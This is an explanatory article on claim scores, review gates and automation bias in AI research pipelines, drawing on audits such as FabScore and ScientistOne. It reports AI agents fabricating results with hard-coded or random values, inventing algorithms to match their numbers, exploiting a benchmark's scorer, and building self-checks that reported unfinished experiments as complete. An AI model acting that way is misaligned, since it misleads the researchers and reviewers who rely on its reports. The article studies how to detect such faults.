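# Automated claim scores as stopping points in AI research pipelines: human review and automation bias

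## Research pipelines, claim scores and review gates

AI systems now do research from the first question to the finished paper, and they write papers much faster than people can read them. Some of these systems score each statement in a draft by how well the evidence supports it, then pause the work until a person has ruled on the statements that need a decision. The scores are meant to direct reviewers' limited attention, but people tend to be less careful about statements a machine has already approved.

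### The OpenAI release of October 2026

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased internal model, covering 372 open problems. It withdrew three of them the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had broken an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. Another 14 papers needed repairs, which Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, consider normal at the frontier of mathematics. According to the Chinese financial news site 金融界, in *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), the revisions ranged from patched proofs and corrected theorem statements to one outdated citation.

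Producing the papers took little human effort. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reported that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. OpenAI estimated in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the average result used about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing. Human readers get no similar speed-up, and one paper in the release, on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, is 199 pages long.

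Lean is a programming language that lets a computer verify every step of a mathematical proof. About 45% of the papers included Lean code, and none of the three withdrawn papers did, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about doing mathematics in Lean. Leech and colleagues put the share with a complete Lean certificate at 42%. When a Lean proof compiles, it proves the statement written in the code, but a person still has to confirm that the code and the paper state the same theorem.

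The comparison can go wrong in small ways. Xena gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which holds that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any n of 3 or more. The Lean version looks right, but Lean counts zero as a natural number, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. Someone would soon notice this mistake because no proof of a false statement compiles, but a proof would compile if the mistake had made the theorem easier and left it true.

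Of 290 theorems with Lean code in the OpenAI release, Xena found about 38 whose code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never said that the code covered more. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later, Xena reported that people had still not compared them systematically, though it saw no reason to expect failures.

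OpenAI acknowledged in its repository notes that the manuscripts were at different stages of verification and that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026). Much of the human review followed publication. Other pipelines put the human decision earlier and use an automatic verdict to determine when to ask for it.

### Claims, scores and gates

A research pipeline is a series of software steps, many of them run by language models, that leads from a question to a written research result. Some steps are more automated than others. In their survey *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) call a system an autonomous research agent only if it, rather than a person, chooses the next action within at least one stage of the research. Their definition covers a program that only proposes hypotheses as well as a full pipeline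 from idea to manuscript.

Suppose a pipeline tests a new way of training an image classifier and drafts a paper containing the sentences "Accuracy rose from 81.2% to 84.6%" and "The gain comes from the new training schedule." Each is a claim, which is one checkable statement in a research output. A citation is also a claim. The scorer, which may be a fixed rule or a language model, compares each claim with the evidence the pipeline has stored and returns a claim score. The accuracy figure, which matches the experiment log, scores 0.96, and the explanation scores 0.55.

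The team running the pipeline has set its stop boundary, the score or condition at which the pipeline must halt until a person decides, at 0.80. (In clinical trials, "stopping boundary" is an older term for a statistical limit, fixed in advance, at which an interim result can end the trial early.) The accuracy claim scores at least 0.80 and passes. The explanation scores lower, so the scorer flags it and the pipeline halts at a review gate, where a named person must approve the claim, return it for more work or reject it. The reviewer sees in the log that no experiment changed only the training schedule, and returns the claim.

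The arrangement has worked so far, but the accuracy figure could also be wrong because some of the test images had slipped into the training data. The number in the paper would still match the number in the log, and the score of 0.96 would still be a correct measure of that match. Whether anyone found the error would depend on what "mandatory human review" means in this pipeline.

### Two meanings of mandatory review

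One design is review of flagged claims, in which people see only the claims that the scorer flags. The accuracy claim isn't flagged, so it goes into the paper without anyone reading it. The other design is review of all claims, in which a person must sign off on every claim, usually with its score in view. A reviewer then sees the accuracy claim along with its score of 0.96.

A small calculation with illustrative figures shows how much the designs differ and how easily they converge. Of 1,000 claims, 50 are defective. The scorer's recall, the share of defective claims that it flags, is 80%, so it flags 40 of the 50 and passes 10. It also flags 60 sound claims. The reviewer's catch rate, the share of defective claims shown to the reviewer that the reviewer detects, is 90% for flagged claims. The last two rows differ only in how closely the reviewer examines claims that the scorer passed.

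| Design | Claims read | Defects caught | Defects left in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of flagged claims | 100 | 36 | 14 |
| Review of all claims, catch rate on passed claims 90% | 1,000 | 45 | 5 |
| Review of all claims, catch rate on passed claims 20% | 1,000 | 38 | 12 |

If *r* is the scorer's recall and *c* is the reviewer's catch rate on passed claims, reading every claim instead of only the flagged ones adds (1 − *r*) × *c* to the share of defects caught. With *r* at 0.8, that is 18 percentage points for a reviewer who ignores the score and 4 for one who relies on it. In the last row, the reviewer reads 900 extra claims and finds two more defects. Even that slightly overstates the benefit, because it assumes that a reviewer with 1,000 claims to read checks the flagged ones as carefully as a reviewer with 100.

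Over-trust therefore takes a different form in each design. When people review only flagged claims, nobody checks the claims that pass, however diligent the reviewers are. The people who chose the scorer and set the threshold decided to trust it, probably long before the claim existed. When people must sign off on every claim, they check each one, but less carefully. This second failure is harder to see from outside. Under the first design, the record at least shows that nobody signed the passed claims. Full sign-off puts a signature on every claim, and it looks the same whether the reviewer spent ten minutes on the evidence or glanced at the score.

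Psychologists call the underlying tendency automation bias, which means relying on an automated output more than its accuracy justifies. Reading passed claims more quickly than flagged ones is sensible if passed claims are much less likely to be wrong. In the example, 10 of the 900 passed claims are defective, compared with 40 of the 100 flagged claims. Quicker reading becomes a bias when the reviewer trusts the scorer more than its record justifies, or thinks the score covers more than it does, as when a reader assumes that the presence of Lean code means the whole paper has been verified.

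Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistakes. An omission error is missing a problem because the software did not flag it. A commission error is following wrong advice from the software, such as rejecting one of the 60 sound claims because it was flagged. The type of error can depend on how the screen presents a pass. A reviewer who overlooks the contaminated test data makes an omission error if passed claims carry no mark, but arguably makes a commission error if the screen shows "0.96, supported", because the reviewer has then followed a bad recommendation. The concept comes from research on flight crews and other operators of automated equipment, and most experiments on it involve tasks other than checking research claims.

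### From automated reviewers to required decisions

Automated research predates language models. Ding and colleagues begin with the Robot Scientist program, which by 2004 had automated the cycle of hypothesis, experiment and interpretation in yeast genetics. In 2009 its successor, Adam, became the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge on its own. These systems logged their hypotheses and the origin of each result in machine-readable form, so a person could trace any claim back to its source.

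Language models made pipelines far more general but weakened that link. ChemCrow (2023), which gave a language model a set of chemistry tools, reported that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct outcomes from flawed ones when evaluating its own work. Systems of the same period did better when they had an independent test to run. FunSearch, for example, produced new mathematics by running each program a model proposed and measuring the result before accepting it. Most research claims have no such test, so developers relied on a model's opinion instead.

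The AI Scientist, presented in 2024, starts from a general topic, surveys the literature, generates hypotheses and discards those that are not novel. It then plans and runs experiments, plots the data, writes a paper and reviews it. According to *Paper Pilot* (Jha, Chaudhary and Kulkarni, 2026), the system's developers reported that its automated reviewer came close to human-level performance at scoring papers. However, the reviewer judged each paper as a whole, and a paper can get a respectable overall score even if it contains a false number or an invented reference.

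In 2025, the team submitted three of the system's papers to outside reviewers at a workshop of the International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference. The workshop accepted one. According to Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready*, a critic pointed out that the workshop accepted about 70% of submissions, and the problems with the system's papers included hallucinated references and duplicated figures. Checking each citation is a better way to catch hallucinated references than judging a paper's overall quality. The accepted paper took about 15 hours to produce and cost roughly $140, so human reviewers could expect many more such papers.

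CycleResearcher, another paper-writing system, trains its writing model on feedback from a companion model called CycleReviewer, so the automated scores influence future papers as well as rating finished ones. The writing model could then learn to repeat errors that the reviewer model misses. Zochi, a system from the company Intology, produced a paper that passed peer review at a major computational linguistics conference, but human researchers verified the results before submission, according to Scientific American.

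How well a reviewer can check a claim at a gate depends partly on the records the pipeline has kept. Among 24 runnable systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. The sample is small and leans toward machine-learning research, though the coders agreed more on what a system had released than on interpretive questions such as how autonomous it was. In the earlier example, the reviewer returned the claim about the training schedule because the log showed which experiments had been run. Without the log, the reviewer would have had little more than the claim's wording and its score of 0.55.

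By 2026 some designers had begun to require human decisions. Jha and colleagues argue that earlier systems often allowed human involvement but did not require it at fixed points from idea to final claim, so a weak idea could lead to an invalid method, then an unreliable result, and finally a well-phrased sentence in a paper. Their system, Paper Pilot, has eight gates that only the manuscript's human owner can open, and its model reviewers can advise but not approve.

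## How software scores a research claim

A review gate can stop a pipeline only over claims that the software has found and scored. Most scorers combine two kinds of test, deterministic checks and model judges. A deterministic check is a fixed rule that gives the same answer every time, such as matching a number in a paper to a number in a log. A model judge is a language model that rates a claim or a whole paper, or decides whether to accept it.

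### One number, from table to verdict

Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for papers with an AI system as the main author, received a submission about a method called BiCA. A table in the submission reported a success rate of 85.5 ± 4.5% for BiCA, which the paper defined as the share of trial runs that reached the goal within a step limit. In *FABSCORE*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues checked this number with a scorer of the same name, which compares AI-written papers with the code behind them.

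FabScore uses a coding agent, a language model that can open files and run commands. In the first stage, the agent extracts claims by listing every number in the tables with its row and column headings, every figure label, and every numerical result in the text of the results section. It skips captions, settings such as batch size, and statements that contain no number. In the earlier image classifier example, FabScore would extract the rise in accuracy from 81.2% to 84.6%, but it would never score the claim that the new training schedule caused the gain.

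The agent then performs static analysis, reading the paper and the code without running anything. The script behind the BiCA figure set a base success rate of 0.85 and added random noise instead of counting successful runs. When reading cannot settle a claim, the agent runs the relevant experiment in a third stage and compares the output with the paper.

The fourth stage is the verdict. FabScore has six, and the last column shows how often each came up in the full study.

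| Verdict | What the agent found | Share of 6,978 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | The code, stored results or a new run support the claim | 50.0% |
| No code files | No code that could have produced the result | 28.8%, together with the next row |
| Insufficient evidence | Some relevant material, but too little to decide | |
| Data fabrication | The code uses different data from the paper | 1.4% |
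| Experiment fabrication | The code follows a different procedure from the paper | 16.8% |
| Result fabrication | The numbers conflict with stored results or a new run | 3.0% |

If a claim has several faults, the agent reports the one that comes first in the order data, experiment, result. The BiCA number is an experiment fabrication.

### Rules and model judges at each step

Fixed rules could replace the model at any of these steps, with different consequences at each. A rule for extraction can find every digit in a paper but may not separate results from other numbers. In *ScientistOne*, Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) report that the checker in Google Cloud's research pipeline of the same name treated the "80" in "80GB GPU" as an experimental result and read part of a mathematical subscript as the value −1.0. A model can use context to avoid such mistakes, but two models may divide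 the same table into different claims.

Matching a number in a paper to its source can be hard because papers round numbers and derive new ones. Nam, Jeong and Kim (2026) present MedSci Skills in *Deterministic Integrity Gates for LLM-Assisted Clinical Manuscript Preparation*. The toolkit checks AI-drafted clinical papers by rule wherever a rule is enough. They tried to trace 136 numerical claims from three demonstration manuscripts to locked results tables. Of these, 74 (54%) matched a table value exactly, 48 (35%) were rounded or derived versions of a value, and 14 (10%) had no match. The exact matching was automatic, but sorting the rest took some human judgment.

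A tolerance prevents false alarms over rounding, but it can hide real errors. ScientistOne accepts a number that is within 5% of the logged value. Suppose the log recorded 81.2% accuracy for the new training method and the paper reported 84.6%. These differ by about 4%, so the claim would pass even though the method had brought no improvement.

Comparing a paper with a log also tests only whether the pipeline copied the number correctly. If the BiCA script had logged the 85.5% it generated, the claim would have passed. Rerunning the script would not expose the problem either, because it would produce another number near 85%. FabScore caught the fault because a model read the code and compared it with the paper's definition of success.

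A numeric verdict can look more precise than it is. *Evidence-Based Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) describes a system that stores each claim with its evidence, assumptions, uncertainty, location in the source and a label for how it was verified. The system gives a default confidence of 0.75 to any claim that a model extracted and nobody reviewed. If a team used that confidence as its claim score and set the stop boundary at 0.70, every such claim would pass.

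### FabScore's results on 144 papers

Chen and colleagues ran FabScore on 144 AI-written papers with code, drawn from three automated research systems and Agents4Science. Of the 6,978 claims it extracted, FabScore labelled 21.2% as fabricated. A claim counts as fabricated if the paper and the code disagree, or if the reported results differ from those the code produces, whether or not there was any intent to deceive. Of the 1,174 experiment fabrications, 44.6% involved simulated or hard-coded values in place of part of the experiment, as with BiCA. Another 24.0% came from formulas or metrics that computed the wrong value, and 3.5% were ordinary software bugs.

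A simple log check could catch roughly 12% of the 1,479 claims that FabScore labelled as fabricated. FabScore classed 206 of them as result fabrications, and 85.9% of those, or about 177, conflicted with a log or another stored file. The share may be somewhat higher, because a claim with faults in both its procedure and its number gets only the experiment label. Even so, most of the problems FabScore found were in how the code produced a number.

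FabScore labelled as fabricated 0.4% of the claims in papers from FARS, a 2026 system, and 53.6% of the claims in papers from MLR-Agent, a 2025 system. At Agents4Science, where people could take part in the work, 59.3% of the accepted papers and 81.5% of the rejected papers in the sample contained at least one fabrication. The sources differ in their models, their research problems and the amount of starting code they provide, so the comparison cannot show which of these caused the differences in rates.

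A team using FabScore at a review gate would also have to decide how to handle the 28.8% of claims (about 2,010) that FabScore could not verify. If the team flagged them, reviewers would have to check half of all claims. If the team let them pass, some claims would get through because the agent could find no code to contradict them.

Agents4Science also used AI reviewers, so Chen and colleagues could compare the AI reviews with FabScore. FabScore reported 1,027 fabrications in 38 of the conference papers, and the AI reviews had criticised only 142 of them (13.8%). They criticised 51.9% of the data fabrications, the highest share for any type, and 10.2% of the experiment fabrications, the lowest. Of the 49 reviews that caught a fabrication, 63.3% did so through a contradiction within the paper and 4.1% through a mismatch between the paper and the code.

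The comparison is slightly unfair to the AI reviewers. A language model did the counting and credited a review only if it criticised the specific claim, so a review that dismissed a whole table as implausible might have received no credit for the individual numbers in it. But the gap is large, and it is consistent with the reviews being based on text alone, which would not have shown that BiCA's success rate came from a random number generator.

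### How many fabrications FabScore misses

Six AI researchers checked FabScore's detections in 30 of the papers. Two of them judged each detection independently and then agreed on a verdict. Chen and colleagues tested two coding agents this way. With Claude Code, the experts confirmed 142 of the 144 fabrications FabScore reported, a precision of 98.6%. With Codex, they confirmed 270 of 337, or 80.1%. Codex's most common mistake was reporting an experiment fabrication when the experts thought there was too little evidence to decide.

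The experts examined only the claims that FabScore had flagged, because finding every fabrication in a paper by hand takes too much work. The study therefore did not measure recall, but the results for the two agents give an upper limit on it.

Suppose that both agents faced the same claims. The experts confirmed 270 of Codex's detections, so the 30 papers contain at least 270 fabrications. Claude Code found 142 confirmed fabrications, so its recall is at most

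142 / 270 ≈ 53%.

The upper limit on Claude Code's recall falls further if it found some fabrications that Codex missed. If the two agents shared only 71 confirmed detections, the papers would contain at least 270 + 142 − 71 = 341 fabrications, and Claude Code's recall would be at most 42%. Any fabrications that both agents missed would lower it further.

The assumption may not hold, because the coding agent also extracts the claims, and the two agents may have split the papers differently. If Codex listed ten table cells where Claude Code listed one result, a single fault could count ten times for Codex. Chen and colleagues do not report how many detections the agents had in common, so the 53% is a limit only if the assumption holds.

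It still shows that we can infer little about the claims that pass from a precision of 98.6%. In the earlier example with 50 defects among 1,000 claims, a scorer with 80% recall passed 10 defects. At 53% recall, it would pass about 24.

Chen and colleagues chose Claude Code for the full study because they consider precision critical in detecting fabrications. That makes sense for an audit that publishes findings about other people's papers. At a review gate, however, a person checks each flag before anything happens, so a false alarm adds some reading time. If the two agents' counts are comparable, Codex would have flagged 128 more real fabrications than Claude Code, but raised 67 false alarms instead of 2. For most gates, finding those extra fabrications seems worth checking the extra false alarms.

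### Checking claims as the pipeline writes

FabScore works on finished papers. *AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 23-stage research pipeline that checks numbers and citations before it releases a paper. When the experiments end, the pipeline builds a registry of measured values that holds the mean, the standard deviation and the result of every individual run for each experimental condition. The writing agent can read the registry but cannot change it.

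The pipeline gives the writing agent tables already filled from the registry. After the agent writes the draft, a verifier extracts every number from it and looks for each one under the matching condition, so a baseline's accuracy cannot support a claim about the new method. One unmatched number in the abstract, experiments or results section is enough for the pipeline to reject the whole document, so this stopping point doesn't need a score. In other sections, the pipeline replaces an unmatched number with a visible placeholder.

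AutoResearchClaw also does not start a draft if the experiments produced no usable measurements. In a separate experiment on human involvement, 11 of 13 invalid runs ended at this point. The causes included missing software, datasets that would not load and experiments too large for their time budget. Liu and colleagues defend the block as a safety check but acknowledge that it does not distinguish between these causes. They propose stating the cause in the draft instead.

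The pipeline checks each citation with up to four lookups. It looks for the reference's DOI, a permanent identifier for publications, in the CrossRef database, searches for similar titles in OpenAlex, checks any identifier from the preprint server arXiv, and falls back on Semantic Scholar. A language model then assesses the reference's relevance and labels it verified, suspicious or hallucinated. The pipeline removes references labeled hallucinated. The lookups can establish that a publication exists, but its relevance depends on the model's assessment.

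ScientistOne links claims to evidence before it writes the paper. Meng and colleagues distinguish four types of claim:

- A citation must refer to a real publication whose content fits the paper's description of it.
- A number must trace back to a recorded output.
- A description of a method must match the code.
- A conclusion must follow from other claims that have evidence of their own.

The pipeline first writes an outline that tags each factual claim with its source, such as a line in the experiment log. A deterministic step called Ground checks that each source exists and that the reported score matches the best run. A model judge called Critic then looks for problems that a lookup cannot detect, such as exaggeration or an unfair baseline. The pipeline revises the outline and repeats both steps until the problems are gone or it stops making progress.

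Turning the outline into prose can introduce new errors, so a claim verifier also checks the draft. It compares numbers with the evaluation logs and descriptions of methods with the experiment logs. For citations, a model judges whether the cited paper's abstract supports the sentence. Another model then rewrites the flagged sentences to fit their sources. According to the paper, this step also deletes claims with no support. However, *Science One Framework* (Meng and Pfister, 2026), Google's own summary of the system, says the step restates such claims more cautiously instead of removing them.

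Across 15 papers, the verifier extracted 639 numerical claims and passed 627. Meng and colleagues inspected the 12 failures and found at most two to four real mismatches. At least eight were therefore false alarms, mostly caused by extraction errors such as the "80GB GPU".

No person takes part in these repairs. The last step also strips the evidence tags from the text, so a human reviewer who received only the final paper would see neither the flags nor the links to the evidence. To be useful at a review gate, a verifier like this one would have to send its records with the paper.

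### An audit of five research systems

Meng and colleagues also designed an audit that works on any system's finished papers. It has four parts:

- Score verification runs the submitted code again and compares the result with the paper. It allows a difference of 1% or three standard deviations across five runs, whichever is larger.
- A check for specification violations asks model judges whether the code breaks the rules of the task, for instance by exploiting the program that scores it. The majority decides.
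- Reference verification looks up each reference in several academic databases, and a model examines near-matches.
- Method-code alignment asks model judges whether the paper describes the algorithm that the code runs, again by majority vote.

The audit covered 15 papers from each of five systems. Score verification left out one of the five tasks because that task's results depend on the hardware.

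| System | Score reproduced | Broke the task's rules | References not found | Method matched code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

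Google tested its own system against competing systems that it had adapted to the tasks. Meng and colleagues warn that AI Scientist v2 was poorly suited to the benchmark, which distorts that system's figures for rule-breaking and for matching methods to code.

AutoResearchClaw's results are the most informative here because the system has its own registry and citation check. Its scores often failed to reproduce because the submitted code relied on helper files missing outside the pipeline, or because the pipeline had used a slightly different evaluation program. A number can match the registry even when nobody else can reproduce it. One AutoResearchClaw paper reported a score of 1,538,006.69 on a benchmark that runs from 0 to 1. The system had computed that value as an internal measure of something else.

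The three missing references were the same entry, which the pipeline copied into three papers from a hand-curated list that ships with AutoResearchClaw. The list gives a real paper the informal title "SGD with Momentum". The descriptions of methods were a larger weakness, because the writing stages had no access to the code's logic and invented algorithms to go with the results. One paper reported a score within about 3% of the re-run average, but the code contained none of the main features of the algorithm the paper described.

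The audit's model judges were inconsistent. Papers from AI-Researcher, DeepScientist and ScientistOne all used the same exploit, rearranging a table's columns in a way the scoring program did not check. A majority of the judges flagged it in the AI-Researcher paper. Only two of five flagged it in the DeepScientist paper and one of five in the ScientistOne paper, so both papers passed. The zero in ScientistOne's row therefore includes a paper that the authors themselves say contains the exploit.

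Human reviewers confirmed every flag from the first three checks and a sample of the judgments on method-code alignment. As with FabScore, nobody measured how much the audit missed. Meng and colleagues expect the true failure rates to be higher than reported.

### A test with planted defects

Measuring recall requires knowing where the errors are, so one way to do it is to plant them. Nam and colleagues put 27 known defects, one at a time, into copies of clean manuscripts and related files, and ran the deterministic check that targets each defect. They then tested a language model on the same 27 defects, using a single prompt that asked it to list every problem it could find. The deterministic checks found all 27 defects and raised no matching flags on the clean versions, while the model found 11.

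| Type of defect | Planted | Found by deterministic checks | Found by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations and references | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Arithmetic and sample numbers | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Conclusions beyond the study design | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reporting guidelines | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Style and analysis code | 14 | 14 | 2 |

The totals understate how well the model judged research claims. Fourteen of the defects were breaches of style conventions or faults in analysis code. Some, such as too many dashes, are not what a general reviewer would call errors. Others were in scripts or reference files, which the model could not see because it read only the prose. It found nine of the other 13 defects.

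The perfect result for the deterministic checks needs similar care, because Nam and colleagues built the toolkit themselves and tested each check on a type of defect it was designed to catch. The test shows that the checks work as intended, but it can't measure how many unforeseen errors they would miss in real papers. It also leaves out fabricated DOIs and wrong author lists, two common concerns with AI-written papers, because detecting them requires a live database. Nam and colleagues gave the model one prompt and one attempt.

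Fixed rules can also be consistently wrong. One check flagged a demonstration paper for failing to account for a confounder, a factor that could distort the result. The analysis had adjusted for that factor, but the rule treated the paper's main table as grouping people by exposure when it grouped them by outcome. The same rule would misfire on every paper with that layout. A developer can reproduce such an error and correct the rule, which is harder when a model judge's vote changes.

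### One score for a whole paper

The AI Scientist's automated reviewer scores papers instead of claims. A language model reviews each paper five times under the guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, rating soundness, presentation and contribution, among other things (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026, *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*). The model then acts as a senior reviewer and combines the five reviews into a decision to accept or reject.

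Yamada and colleagues compared these decisions with those of the International Conference on Learning Representations. They used balanced accuracy, which averages the share of accepted papers that the reviewer accepts and the share of rejected papers that it rejects. The automated reviewer reached 69% on papers from 2017 to 2024 and 66% on papers from 2025, which were too recent to be in the model's training data. The human figure, also 66%, comes from a 2021 NeurIPS experiment in which two committees independently reviewed the same submissions. The comparison with humans is only approximate because the two tests used different papers.

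The averages are close, but the humans and the model made opposite mistakes.

| Reviewer | Rejected papers it accepted | Accepted papers it rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Human committee | 17% | 52% |
| Automated reviewer, papers from 2017–2024 | 45% | 17% |
| Automated reviewer, papers from 2025 | 52% | 17% |

The first column matters more because a gate is meant to stop bad work. The automated reviewer accepted about half of the papers that the conference had rejected.

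The test measures agreement with conference decisions, so better accuracy on it would not mean that the automated reviewer can score claims. Conferences also weigh novelty and presentation, and they accept papers with false numbers, as the 59.3% figure for accepted Agents4Science papers suggests. A score for the whole paper also does not show a human reviewer which claim to check first.

An overall review score can reflect problems that claim checks miss. Meng and colleagues ran ScholarPeer, an automated reviewer, on their 75 papers. It gave three ScientistOne papers on the same task overall scores of 1, 3 and 8 out of 10. Meng and colleagues attribute ScientistOne's rejections partly to exaggerated phrases such as "near-optimal", which the claim verifier does not fully cover. A low overall score could be a sign that a paper exaggerates its results, but a human reviewer would still have to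 find the exaggerated sentences.

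## What a passing score leaves unchecked

A claim can match its record and still be false. The record may come from a different experiment, the experiment may have been unable to answer the question, or the code may not have measured what the paper says it measured, as with BiCA's success rate.

### Eight identical zeros

Liu and colleagues describe a clear case from their tests of AutoResearchClaw, the pipeline that compares the numbers in a draft with a registry of measured values. Topic T10 was about cross-validation, which estimates how well a model will perform on new data by repeatedly training it on part of the available data and testing it on the rest. The pipeline had to find out which ways of splitting the data work best when data are scarce. One measure was bias, the average gap between the estimate and the model's real performance.

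Running without human input, the pipeline recorded a bias of exactly zero, with zero variance, for all eight strategies it tried. Something had gone wrong, because eight different strategies would hardly produce identical results on small samples. The pipeline still wrote the paper, and the zeros passed the numeric check because they were real measurements that matched the registry.

The software had warned about identical conditions and zero variance, but neither warning stopped the run. The pipeline would have rejected the draft over a single unmatched number, but not over an experiment that could not distinguish between any of its conditions.

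A person reviewing T10 claim by claim might have missed the problem too. The claim "This strategy had zero bias" accurately describes the log and looks like good news. The fault is obvious only to someone who reads the eight claims together. The paper scored only 4.0 out of 10 at the pipeline's final quality gate, but by then the experiments were over.

Liu and colleagues also ran T10 with scripted guidance in place of a human expert. The system was instructed to confirm that the strategies gave different results and to claim only what the logs supported. This run compared nine procedures with distinguishable results, and the paper scored 8.0. Its numbers matched the registry, as the zeros had.

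### Removing the numeric check

The numeric check was still useful. Liu and colleagues ran the pipeline on ten topics with and without the check, keeping the best of three attempts at each topic, and counted a paper as accepted if its quality score was at least 5. Three of the ten papers were accepted with the check and five without it, but a manual audit found that three of those five contained values that appeared in no measurement record.

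A team watching only the acceptance rate would have concluded that the check was hurting the pipeline's performance. With ten topics, the difference between 3 and 5 acceptances could easily be chance. The three papers with untraceable values are harder to dismiss, because they earned passing quality scores even though some of their numbers came from no measurement. The numeric check should have stopped those three, while the quality score exposed T10.

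### 135 follow-up papers

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, tested whether AI agents could produce research that a specialist would accept. They asked nine agents to write follow-ups to 15 computational papers, nearly all from US national laboratories. For each paper, one of its authors proposed an unpublished direction and listed the conditions a successful follow-up would have to meet. The agents received those conditions in advance, along with the original paper, its code and its data, and had no time limit.

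A model judge, GPT-6 Astra, examined each submission's paper, code and logs four times, grading integrity, completeness and whether the work met the scientist's conditions. Of the 135 submissions, 114 failed on integrity, where one failed item was enough. The paper did not match the code in 90 submissions, the reported numbers contradicted the evidence in 85, and the agent had not completed some of the claimed work in 68. Many had several of these faults.

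Of the 21 submissions that passed on integrity, only one was complete, and none met all the scientists' conditions. Some of the missing items were clerical, such as a plan file, but 83 of the 135 submissions also missed the scientific targets. GPT-6 Astra was both the judge and the strongest agent. When Lee and colleagues relaxed the standard to 90% of the items, 13 of GPT-6 Astra's 15 papers passed on integrity and 4 met the scientists' conditions.

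The agents also checked their own work. Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 submissions and found these checks too lenient in 58. In one, Claude Fable 5 had planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but its launch script included them at only one. It then built a completion checker from the script's list, so the checker reported 41 of 41 runs complete even though four planned experiments had never started. Comparing the results with the original plan would have revealed the missing experiments.

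The figure of 114 depends on the judge. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, regraded 30 of the submissions on integrity with Claude Opus 5.5, using the same instructions and rubric but different software to run the judge. The new judge passed 12, whereas the original had passed 6. Nobody has established which judge's verdicts are closer to a human expert's. Each judge was consistent when it graded the same paper again, so rerunning either one would not have revealed the disagreement.

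### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

Agents invented few of the unsupported numbers in these papers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues checked 211 reported results from the benchmark by hand and traced 158 to the right source. Of the other 53, only 6 had no source in the agent's files, and the remaining 47 were real values that belonged to something else.

| What the paper reported | What the matching value in the files was |
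|---|---|
| A fidelity of 0.9992 for the proposed method | The fidelity of the baseline method |
| An error of 0.045 for the proposed encoder | A standard deviation from a different run |
| A multiplier of 1.57 for the number of quantum gates | A log entry timing one step at 1.57 seconds |
| An encoder result of 0.1000 | A setting in the training configuration |

A check that only looked for each number somewhere in the files would have passed 50 of the 53. Large experiments store so many values that nearly any number turns up. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues slightly changed reported numbers to make false ones, 87% of the false numbers also had a match.

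AutoResearchClaw avoids some of these errors by looking for a number only under the matching experimental condition. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a deterministic check for files without such a registry. It compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels on each matching value, such as column headings and file names. It then repeats the comparison with up to ten slightly altered numbers, and certifies the claim only if the original number fits well enough and better than every altered one.

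The check certified 85 of the 211 claims, and human labellers judged 78 of those (92%) to be supported, so a pass is good evidence that the number comes from the right place. A failure to certify is much weaker evidence against a claim, because 80 of the other 126 claims were traceable too. A language model given the same evidence as the human labellers recognised 95% of the traceable claims, but it also passed 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, compared with 7 for the deterministic check.

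A passing score on a paper's main numbers may be weak evidence about the rest. The benchmark's judge used only two or three items per paper to assess whether numbers could be traced, and Claude Opus 5.5, as the agent under test, failed 14% of them. Yet the deterministic check certified only 14% of the numbers in its papers, compared with 63% and 76% for the two OpenAI agents. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suspect that Opus 5.5 reports its main results correctly and is less careful elsewhere, but they have not confirmed this with a larger hand-labelled sample.

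### How good scorers have become

Scorers are improving quickly. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) measured how well language models find errors in research that evaluates public policies. The two University of Zurich economists did this because their project had generated 1,000 such papers between January and April 2026, far too many to check by hand.

Their benchmark uses a list of error types called CRED (Classification of Research Errors and Defects). It covers claims with a definite right answer, such as the source of the data, the statistical method used and the size of the estimated effect. The first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, caught about 30% of the errors. By February 2026 the best models caught five in six, and in July 2026 Codex 5.6 Sol caught 99%. Over the past year, the lowest price of catching half the errors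 has fallen roughly 90-fold.

The 99% comes from what the study calls the single-error pool, where the model's task is to find one known error in a paper. Real papers can contain many more. FabScore reported an average of 27 fabrications per paper across 38 conference papers. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found that recall fell when a paper contained more than one error. The known errors also have to fit a category in CRED, which its creators don't claim is complete, so the test can't measure recall for errors outside those categories.

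A model can also reach high recall more easily by raising many false alarms, and one that flagged everything would have a recall of 100%. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured precision on an earlier model, Codex 5.5, which had the best recall when they chose it. It is therefore still unknown how many false alarms come with the 99% recall.

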